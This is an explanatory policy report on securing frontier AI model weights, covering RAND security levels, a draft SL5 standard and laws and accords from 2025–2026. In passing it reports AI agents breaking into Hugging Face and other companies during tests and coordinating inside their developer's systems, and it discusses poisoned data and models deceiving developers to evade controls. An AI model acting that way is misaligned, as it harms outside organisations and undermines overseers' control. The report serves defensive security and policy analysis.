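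The company has made more progress on isolation than it expected. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and it postponed the first phase of a project on them so staff could work on general security. By October it had built prototype environments to find out how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had given little attention to the corresponding physical security. Its October update doesn't include a figure for the lost productivity, though other labs would find one very useful.

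Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels more directly. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended SL2 for models that could give substantial help with attacks using biological or chemical weapons, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The company added that whether it adopted such measures might depend on whether other labs did. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set its own requirements for models rated "High", including several layers of defence, strict access management and independent audits.

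Those two versions may no longer reflect what either company promises, because labs revise these policies often. Anthropic alone put five versions into effect between February and July 2026.

### Where the labs stand

A lab's written policy does not show how secure its weights are. The most specific public estimate of actual security comes from *Security*, a May 2025 talk by Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group that wants American labs to have the option of SL5. She judged that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on parts of SL4 and some were much lower.

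Thiergart works with the labs, so she is in a good position to judge, but she stressed that this was her own estimate and that no lab had published its level. She also said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. A lab where that happened would fail SL2, regardless of its other security measures.

Her estimate is also a year and a half old. Labs have probably improved their security since then, and Anthropic has described a good deal of its own work on it. Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems in October 2026 but did not reach the weights, so the breach is weak evidence about how well they are protected. It does suggest a gap in supplier security. RAND expects labs to review their suppliers' security at SL2 and bring it up to their own standard at SL3.

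### Research know-how

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's scale to what they call algorithmic insights. These are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems more capable or cheaper to run, such as better ways to clean training data or improve a model after its main training. The study draws on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts, half of whom contributed in writing. It keeps RAND's five classes of attacker and sorts 44 attack routes into nine categories. Six of the routes are new, and most involve watching or talking to people: surveillance inside and outside the building, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing out secrets in conversation, and learning them from former employees.

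A lab can keep a weight file in a few known places, but a training technique may exist in code, documents, messages and the memory of everyone who worked on it, many of whom need it to do their jobs. Workshop participants said that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design used in modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect.

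Stolen weights give a thief one working model, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds later, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole a year of progress could get the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power.

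The five levels for insights build on those for weights, partly because someone with the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. The first two add mostly routine measures, such as encrypted devices and checks when employees leave. At the third level, the lab divides its research into formal compartments, labels sensitive documents and restricts screenshots.

At the fourth level, researchers could not use AI coding assistants that run on outside systems, would have to report certain personal relationships, and would take compulsory holidays so that colleagues could spot anything irregular in their absence. At the fifth, the lab would ban remote work on its most protected ideas and might house researchers on site.

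A lab can choose different security levels for its weights and its research insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that aims for the fourth level for weights and the second for insights. This combination makes sense for many labs because the fourth level disrupts research much more when it also covers insights. Labs can also start with cheap fixes for weaknesses that even amateurs can exploit, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and talkative former employees.

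Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February the company was considering extra protection for its most valuable algorithms as one of its ambitious security projects. By April it had chosen two others: a prototype of an isolated research environment, and a method of verifying that an answer came from a particular set of weights. This method helps detect tampering with a model but does not prevent theft.

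### Objections to the levels

Some of RAND's experts thought that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If they are right, a lab could spend heavily on SL4 or SL5 and still have its weights stolen.

The same worry can also be a reason to ask for more than SL4. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what a lab must do to develop advanced AI safely, argued that SL4 is too low for models that greatly speed up AI research, because it would stop a state's routine operations but not its top priorities, and such a model would obviously be a top priority.

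Both arguments are strongest for the most capable models. For other models, security can deter theft by making it take more of an attacker's resources. A leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations in a year but only a handful at OC5, and stealing from a lab at SL4 would use up one of those few. The state may decide that a model that rivals will match in six months is not worth an OC5 operation. It probably would not decide that about a model that could automate AI research, and SL4 might only delay the theft of that model.

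Another objection is that levels encourage box-ticking. A lab could complete every item on RAND's list and still have a gap that the list does not mention. RAND itself warned that a prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's real needs, and it described its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A lab with nine-tenths of the SL4 measures may be no safer than one at SL2 if the missing measures include control over who enters the building.

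The alternative is to let each lab argue that its own security is adequate, as Anthropic now recommends for the industry. This suits unusual systems better, but it gives outsiders much less to check. The levels supply only security requirements, and a later RAND report on how regulators enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors found that a successful regime also needs capable institutions, verification and enforcement.

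Labs are less likely to treat a security standard as a checklist if testers try to steal the weights. RAND already includes automated and manual attempts at SL4, and a standard could require outsiders to make them at SL3 as well. A successful theft would show that the checklist had missed something, though a failed attempt would not prove that the weights are safe.

The third objection is that secrecy slows research. Thiergart, who wants SL5, accepts much of this. She believes that US security clearances take too long for AI companies, that the strict separation of information common in government programmes would reduce productivity too much, and that labs depend on many foreign staff they could not replace. She also doubts that frontier engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

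Restricting which staff know about research ideas slows research more than restricting access to the weights does. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong protection is necessary and expensive, but disagreed about when it is worth the expense. A lab could limit the slowdown by restricting knowledge of only a few methods and reviewing the list often, since some ideas give a lab an advantage for only a few weeks.

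## The SL5 standard for defence against the most capable states

RAND's definition of SL5 describes the attackers a lab should be able to stop, but a builder or chip supplier could not work from it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) was the first published attempt to turn the level into requirements for a data centre. The preliminary draft, version 0.1, came out in March.

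### Who wrote it, and why it starts with slow projects

The six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. Lisa Thiergart leads the task force with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. About 100 people work on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. The authors thank OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, among others, but note that the people thanked do not necessarily endorse the document. The contributors know how labs work, but some of them would have to follow the standard themselves, which gives them a reason to resist its most burdensome requirements.

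The group wants labs to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A lab would not have to run at that level all the time, but should be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab close to automating AI research. They argue that such a lab's best model would be worth more doing research in-house than serving customers, and that rival states would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage it.

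The target date may be too late. Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group's description of its project, says that without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5.

Because time is short, the SL5 standard begins with the measures that take longest to put in place. A lab can change its password rules in a week, but a chip company has to design in security features before manufacturing starts, so customers have to ask for them years ahead. A lab also needs time to set up a vetting department and work out what employment law allows in each place where it hires.

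Secure buildings also take a long time to prepare. The draft borrows from ICD 705, the US rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle some of their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with shielding against radio signals and normally no windows. All equipment must be wired, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Designing a new building this way is much easier than converting a finished one full of running computers.

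### An overlay of 43 controls

The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. For each control it includes, the standard reprints NIST's wording, then adds guidance or fills in values that NIST leaves to the organisation. The task force chose this form because high-security organisations already use the catalogue and can see at once what is new. The web edition, updated on 4 June, has 43 controls from 10 of the catalogue's 20 families.

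The controls vary a lot in how much new material they contain. Eleven set fairly specific requirements for AI chips. Another ten mostly require the lab to follow NIST's existing guide to supply-chain risk, so the standard seems to reflect a view that the government's advice on suppliers is already close to adequate and that labs need to apply it.

The 43 controls do not stand alone. An earlier draft, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, started from Impact Level 6 (IL6), the US Defense Department's rules for cloud companies that handle information classified as secret. IL6 begins with FedRAMP High, the strictest level for ordinary government cloud services, then adds controls for national security systems, an overlay for classified information and further defence requirements. Where two of these sets conflict, the one added later takes precedence. The draft changed some of IL6's selections and added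 new controls. It also offered optional extras for a lab that distrusts its construction firm or treats its own AI as a possible insider threat.

The March version still relies on IL6, but it contains only the additions to IL6 and leaves the detailed mapping to a later revision. None of its 43 controls comes from NIST's families on incident response, audit records or staff training, so a lab would have to get those from IL6. Publishing the controls that take a long time to implement first makes sense if the aim is to influence the buildings and chips that companies are ordering now, but nobody can yet assess a lab against a complete SL5 standard.

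### Five of the controls

The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains smaller areas called Weight Enclaves, which hold the model weights and the systems that need direct access to them.

NIST's control on exfiltration requires an organisation to prevent data from leaving and to test whether data can still get out. SL5 also requires hardware to cap the rate at which data leaves an enclave, as a defence against an intruder who has beaten every other protection undetected. Thiergart and colleagues leave the size of the cap to each lab. The size matters because the attackers SL5 is meant to stop can spend years on one operation. To make the theft of a one-terabyte file take three years, a lab would have to limit outgoing data to about 85 kilobits per second, or roughly 1,800 words per second. A few hundred researchers could manage with that. But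 the standard is meant for automated research, and 10,000 AI agents that each write ten words a second would need more than 50 times as much.

The paper suggests some ways round this. A lab could delete the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, but it would then have to monitor that reasoning inside. Or the best model could send out only research plans, which less capable models elsewhere on the network would carry out.

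Under a control in NIST's configuration family, a computer may run only software that the organisation has approved. Inside an enclave, the SL5 version extends this to all code, which the lab must test and cryptographically sign before it runs. It also bans interactive coding, in which a researcher writes a few lines, runs them and looks at the result. This is meant to stop someone with legitimate access, or an AI model, from writing a short program to copy the weights. The rules are looser on the wider network, where models can run experiments they have written, but only in confined environments.

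The acquisition control is the best example of a long lead time. NIST asks organisations to put security requirements in their purchase contracts. The SL5 version lists what a contract for AI chips must include, such as memory that the host server cannot read, encrypted links between chips, and protection against physical tampering. These features should prevent an attacker from reading the weights, even one who has taken over the server or has the chip in hand. Labs can't buy such chips today. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and chip companies don't promise security against physical attacks. The SL5 standard treats it as uncertain whether suitable chips will be ready in time.

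NIST tells organisations to screen staff before giving them access and to decide for themselves when to rescreen them. The SL5 draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels and sets a rescreening interval for each, from 18 months at the lowest level to 13 at the highest. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the top two levels also require interviews with the employee and with people who know them. The aim is to catch employees whom a foreign state has recruited, threatened or planted.

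Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that labs may need the government's help. They also have not settled how to vet foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring California and Illinois law permits. These are large gaps for companies based mostly in California that employ many foreign engineers.

The control that differs most from ordinary security practice covers incoming data. Under NIST's version, an organisation sets rules for where information may travel. The SL5 version requires a lab to hold everything from outside, including text, code, images and audio, in a separate staging area until automated checks have cleared it. People review whatever the checks flag. This screening is meant to catch poisoned training data and hidden instructions that could make the lab's models sabotage their own work.

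Thiergart argued in her 2025 talk that sabotage will matter more if China catches up, since a country with an equally good model has less to gain from stealing one and more to gain from slowing its rival. Her argument is a good answer to the objection that weights lose their value once competitors match them, because a lab would still need protection from sabotage.

This control is also the least ready. The authors call the best available detection "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", the only ones SL5 is meant to add protection against. The staging area is still worth having because a lab that records what data it let in, and which version of the checks it used, can screen that data again when the checks improve.

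### The cost to research

Thiergart and colleagues say they want strong security without slowing research, and parts of the design reflect this. Staff can reach the network from secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, so engineers do not have to move to a remote data centre. Most experiments run outside the enclaves, under the looser rules.

Other parts of the standard would be very disruptive. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. Data that exceeds the cap on outgoing traffic must travel on encrypted drives. Labs that spread the training of one model over several sites exchange data between them constantly, and the standard acknowledges that such training "may prove infeasible" under the rule. It speculates that sites might swap updates by courier once a day. The standard would relax the requirement if someone showed that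 long-distance encrypted connections are safe against a leading state, and it asks for evidence.

The rules on escorts may be harder to follow than intended. Staff can use the network only from inside the secure areas. Only people at the highest sensitivity level may enter those areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Read literally, these rules would require a lab either to clear most of its researchers to the level reserved for custodians of the weights or to have somebody accompany them all day. Clearing most researchers would weaken the idea of a small trusted group, and escorting them all day is hardly practical. The next version should probably have separate rules for offices and for the rooms that hold the weights.

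A lab also could not sell a model over the internet while keeping it at SL5, because an SL5 network has no outside connections. It could sell weaker models and keep its best one for research. For a company that depends on sales of its newest model, the lost revenue may exceed the cost of the shielding and guards.

The draft does not estimate the price. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the American think tank IFP, Nevo calls for a national programme in which the US government would own the facilities and work with companies to run them. Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report on model weights, says full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions in funding". That figure is hard to use because large AI data centres already cost tens of billions of dollars, and the essay does not separate the cost of the security from the cost of the computers.

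Nobody seems to have published a figure for the loss of research speed either.

The case for preparing early is fairly strong even without these numbers. The forum post *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* argues that waiting would hurt productivity more, because a lab in an emergency would have to force its engineers to use whatever it could put together quickly. Nevo wants the US to develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them, and says that this does not in itself slow AI progress. That is true of research on better chips or software but less true of buildings, since a company has to pay for a shielded data centre whether or not it ever switches to SL5.

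### Whether it could stop a top-priority operation

Thiergart and colleagues define SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" the top-priority operations of the world's most capable institutions. This definition does not guarantee that the defence would hold, but showing that it plausibly could still requires some evidence.

Outsiders could check some components directly, for example by measuring whether the hardware cap on outgoing data works. The draft requires encryption devices that have passed a US government validation scheme, with two from different suppliers on each connection between facilities so that a hidden flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Under the draft, labs would also test a sample of their AI chips before accepting them. Such tests would show that the parts work, but an attacker with years to prepare will look for a way around them.

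The draft does not show which controls block each of RAND's 38 ways to steal weights. Adding this would take little work, and it would show for which routes the defence depends on methods the authors consider inadequate, such as private vetting.

A simulated attack would be more convincing. IFP's essay proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and the credentials of real insiders. Commercial testers can't reproduce all of these methods.

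Even a long run of failed attacks would leave considerable doubt about a lab's security. Suppose a lab survived 12 consecutive quarterly tests, each an independent attempt by a team as good as the real attacker. Those results would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with about a 22% chance that the next attempt would succeed. But each test would be far smaller than the operation it imitated, because RAND allows these attackers $1 billion and several years, and no government will spend that much on a rehearsal.

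Reports about US government networks are also discouraging, because SL5 borrows many of its rules from the US government. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says US officials suspect that hackers tied to China got into sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* describes some of the systems as classified. How much this counts against SL5 depends on how isolated those networks were, since a system with a route to the internet is a poor comparison for an enclave without one. Still, a lab should not assume that copying the government's rules will keep a leading state out.

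It is also unclear who would judge the evidence. Under the draft, the lab's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the building. The draft lists whether this gives meaningful assurance as an open question. It probably does not, because the certifier works for the company that needs the certificate. Outside assessors need access, as a dispute in December 2026 showed. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that security reviews put both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without seeing its internal systems.

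A US intelligence agency is the most credible judge of whether a company meets SL5, since it knows how other states attack and can mount similar operations. It would keep its methods secret, so the public would have to accept its verdict without seeing the reasoning. It might also keep quiet about a previously unknown flaw so that it could use the flaw itself. Even so, its verdict would be much more credible than a company's assessment of itself.

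For now, the claim is best treated as a design goal. The cap on outgoing data, the isolated network and the chip requirements give reasonable grounds for thinking that a lab could make remote theft of its weights extremely difficult. The grounds for thinking it could defend against bribed employees and poisoned data are much weaker, because the authors say they lack adequate methods for both.

### Omissions and commitments

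Apart from the controls that IL6 would supply, the standard's most important omission is specific measures against AI models that work against their own developer. Thiergart and colleagues leave these to later versions, though they treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider and say that defences against states will help to contain it.

The break-ins during testing in July 2026, four months after the draft, make this more urgent. A network without outside connections would probably have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face. But those agents also coordinated inside OpenAI's systems, and the 43 controls do little to prevent that. The next version could start with the earlier catalogue's optional overlay on AI as an insider threat.

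No lab appears to have publicly committed to meeting the standard. Anthropic came closest to promising this kind of protection in an earlier version of its policy, quoted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, which said a future security standard "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". The current policy only recommends SL4 for the industry. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that its current safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of unknown flaws, and that no other frontier developer's safeguards do either.

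The reluctance is understandable because, as Nevo points out, a company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model, and it falls behind if it spends heavily on security while its competitors do not. Thiergart has suggested that governments reward labs that reach a high security level with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. These rewards are well chosen because labs are short of power and construction. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom Faisal quotes, goes further and thinks governments should require labs to do more. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the labs' security as its own responsibility rather than leave it to the companies as a business decision.

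A lab that wants to be ready by 2028 would need to be negotiating with chip companies and designing buildings already, before this argument is settled. Its purchase contracts and construction plans would therefore be better evidence of its intentions than another policy document.

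## Laws and government agreements on securing frontier models

The main laws on frontier AI largely leave labs to decide how much security is enough, and do not require SL5 or any other level on RAND's scale. They differ in whether a government can check a lab's decision and what it can do if the lab decides badly.

### The EU AI Act's security duty

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever their offices are. It places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Under Article 55, these providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

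The Act does not define "adequate". Its introductory text mentions theft and accidental leaks and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data, but this text guides interpretation and creates no duties. A company reading only the Act could not tell whether it had to keep out a lone criminal or a foreign intelligence service.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more precise. Each signatory must write a "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given its models' current and near-future capabilities. The company must then adopt the measures listed in an appendix, such as tracking every copy of the weights, or substitutes that achieve the same objectives.

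Earlier drafts went further, asking for security that met at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final code drops that reference but keeps much of the substance, since it still covers criminals and insiders, the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. RAND, however, also specifies those attackers' skill, numbers and budget, while a signatory to the final code can write "insiders" in its goal and decide for itself how skilled to assume they are. Anthropic has signed the code, and its ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders. The Commission would have to judge whether that exclusion is acceptable.

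The phrase about other expected attackers could be the most demanding part, because a lab that has publicly warned about Chinese espionage would struggle to argue that it does not expect a state to try to steal its best model.

The code also exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download, which lets labs move their security spending to newer models.

OpenAI and Google signed the code as well. Meta refused in 2025, but Article 55 still binds it, so it has to show by some other means that its security is adequate. The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance. Signatories must send it a report on each model's risks and safeguards, and report any serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. The public doesn't see most of this material.

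### Europe's first enforcement cases

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

The AI Office first used these powers on OpenAI and Anthropic, after their models broke into outside organisations during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced in October that the office had sent requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The companies had already volunteered some documents, but the office thought them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises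 a Euronews report.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all (Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. That is a good defence for a purely internal model, such as the research model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. It is a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, because OpenAI sells it, though the exact date of its release in Europe could matter. The exclusion does not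 apply to testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so an accidental escape probably doesn't count as such testing.

People familiar with the European Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives some support to this view, because it requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale. On that reading, a company that already has a model on the market would have to assess what the same model might do in later tests. The companies may object that the break-ins happened before the Commission had any power to fine them.

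If the Commission loses this argument, European law will leave a large gap at the stage when most of the year's break-ins by labs' own models occurred. A broad research exclusion could also leave a new model's weights unprotected against theft until launch.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. This computing threshold is ten times the European one. Both thresholds will become less reliable if developers learn to make equally dangerous models with less computing power.

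Each of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. Among other things, it must describe the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against modification or transfer by internal or external parties. The act lets the company choose those practices, so a developer could comply by accurately describing weak security and then maintaining it.

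Even so, the act lets the state enforce policies that labs used to write purely for themselves. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Previously, outsiders had no obvious way to enforce a lab's promises. The act also protects employees who report certain dangers, and who may be the most likely to know when a lab has broken a promise. But $1 million is trivial for a frontier lab, so the embarrassment of a public case would probably hurt more than the penalty. Companies may also remove details from their published frameworks to protect their security, which is reasonable but leaves readers with less to check.

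The reporting rules are narrow. Developers normally have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". Unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign state copied a lab's best model and used it for years without killing or injuring anyone, that definition would not require the lab to report the theft. The Hugging Face attack would not clearly qualify either, as nobody was hurt. It might fit another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. That category applies only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

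The act goes further than a rule that applies only when a model is released. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, and the company must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. This partly meets Toh's call for rules that cover non-public uses of advanced models.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, would have required developers to describe protections against unauthorised access, including by "sophisticated actors". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from the $10 million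 and $30 million the legislature originally wanted.

New York will hear about incidents much sooner than California, but its law gives no more guidance than California's on how secure model weights should be. The Illinois law, which takes effect on the same day as New York's, differs by requiring large developers to safeguard their weights as well as publish how they do it.

### Defence contracts

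The US government can also set security requirements as a customer. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys. The framework must address threats including insiders, tampering with models or training data, and theft. Congress told the Pentagon to build on existing rules, such as NIST's publications and the certification scheme for defence suppliers, and to apply stricter requirements where the risk is greater.

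A contract is a strong way to enforce a security rule because the buyer can demand evidence before it pays, and a supplier that lies about its security risks losing the business and facing a fraud case. But the framework binds no company until the Pentagon puts it into contracts, and then it binds only companies that want those contracts. A lab might also meet the requirements on a separate system for military customers while keeping the same weights on a less secure one. The Pentagon could close that gap by applying the requirements to every copy of any model it uses.

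### The order on voluntary testing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by refusing to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". The order still directs agencies to develop cybersecurity standards for advanced models and asks the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Trump signed order to promote advanced AI innovation and security* (2026).

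Developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they offer it to other trusted partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is probably enough to measure how well a model finds and exploits flaws, but it leaves little time to fix those the model finds.

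No company has to take part. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or advance approval for models. In August the administration went over its testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

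Keeping the test questions secret is defensible, because a developer could train its model to pass a published test and an attacker could learn from the questions. The government has much less reason to hide which models it tests, what results would concern it and how it would respond to them. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer passed.

The government's June export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had already shown that it could do a great deal without a licensing law. But export controls are crude for this purpose because they let officials stop a product without telling the developer in advance what safeguards officials would accept.

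### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The accord followed disclosures over the summer that models had broken into real companies. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers. Each company should:

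- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure they do not break into systems
- have an internal team check that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this

The accord's four layers are a conventional arrangement, much like the one banks use to control financial risk. They are quite well suited to preventing failures like OpenAI's, where staff saw several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face but the company carried on testing. An internal team with access to the board might have stopped it. The accord does much less to prevent outsiders from stealing a model, since none of the layers protects model weights.

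The accord also creates no penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later.

At first the agreement had no deadlines either. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to some in December. By the end of that month, each company should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

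Outsiders will easily be able to confirm some of this, such as whether a company has named its auditor. But the auditors have no deadline. Each company will also write the minimum standards that its own auditor applies, so an audit could find that a company fully complies with a poor standard. Publishing even a short summary of the audits would make them far more useful to customers and to the companies that labs might harm.

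### Congress

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would have required reviews of advanced models. He used a procedure that fails if a single senator objects, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The bill's failure is therefore weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for it.

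Earlier in September the Senate also blocked a Republican bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which he had brought forward under the same procedure (Anadolu Agency, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A more ambitious draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). It would also override state AI laws. If Congress passed the override in a weaker bill without these provisions, companies could be freed from their duties under California, New York and Illinois law, with little federal regulation to replace them.

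### The FTC and the courts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A lab that advertises strong security but doesn't provide it risks an FTC case based on its own claims. A lab can reduce this risk by promising less, unless another law requires it to make such promises.

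OpenAI also faces a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. A legal advocacy group and a law firm brought the case under a California computer-crime law that allows victims to sue, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defence. Duball links that argument to California's frontier AI act, but another state law, AB 316, addresses it more directly. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred companies that develop or use AI from claiming as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

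The computer-crime law mostly covers people who "knowingly" enter a system without permission, and OpenAI says its staff did not know about the attack while it was happening. The plaintiffs may argue that the company knew enough from the earlier warnings. If a court rejects that argument, victims of this kind of accident may need to rely on ordinary negligence, and would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. The security practices OpenAI has since adopted could help show what reasonable care looks like, though a defendant will argue that it learned them only from the accident.

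### Self-regulation and liability

Trump defends self-regulation partly on practical grounds. In *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, Duball and Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report that he told reporters it is hard to bring in outsiders to inspect models because "they're very complex", and that the companies have every reason to behave because "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". He expects the companies to police one another. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, but accepts that it leaves questions open. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the accord balances regulation with the freedom companies need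 to innovate, including in safety.

The argument about complexity applies better to judging what a model might do than to judging ordinary security. Labs do know their systems better than any regulator, and a voluntary agreement can change in weeks when a law might take years. But an outside inspector can check whether a test environment has an open internet connection without understanding neural networks.

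The claim that companies have everything at stake looks weaker. In the same week as the accord, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Its models had broken into another company two months earlier, which investors evidently did not regard as ruinous. OpenAI did hold back a new model that week over safety concerns, so a company under public scrutiny can show restraint without a law. But companies lack a reason to keep doing so when the attention fades or a competitor gets ahead.

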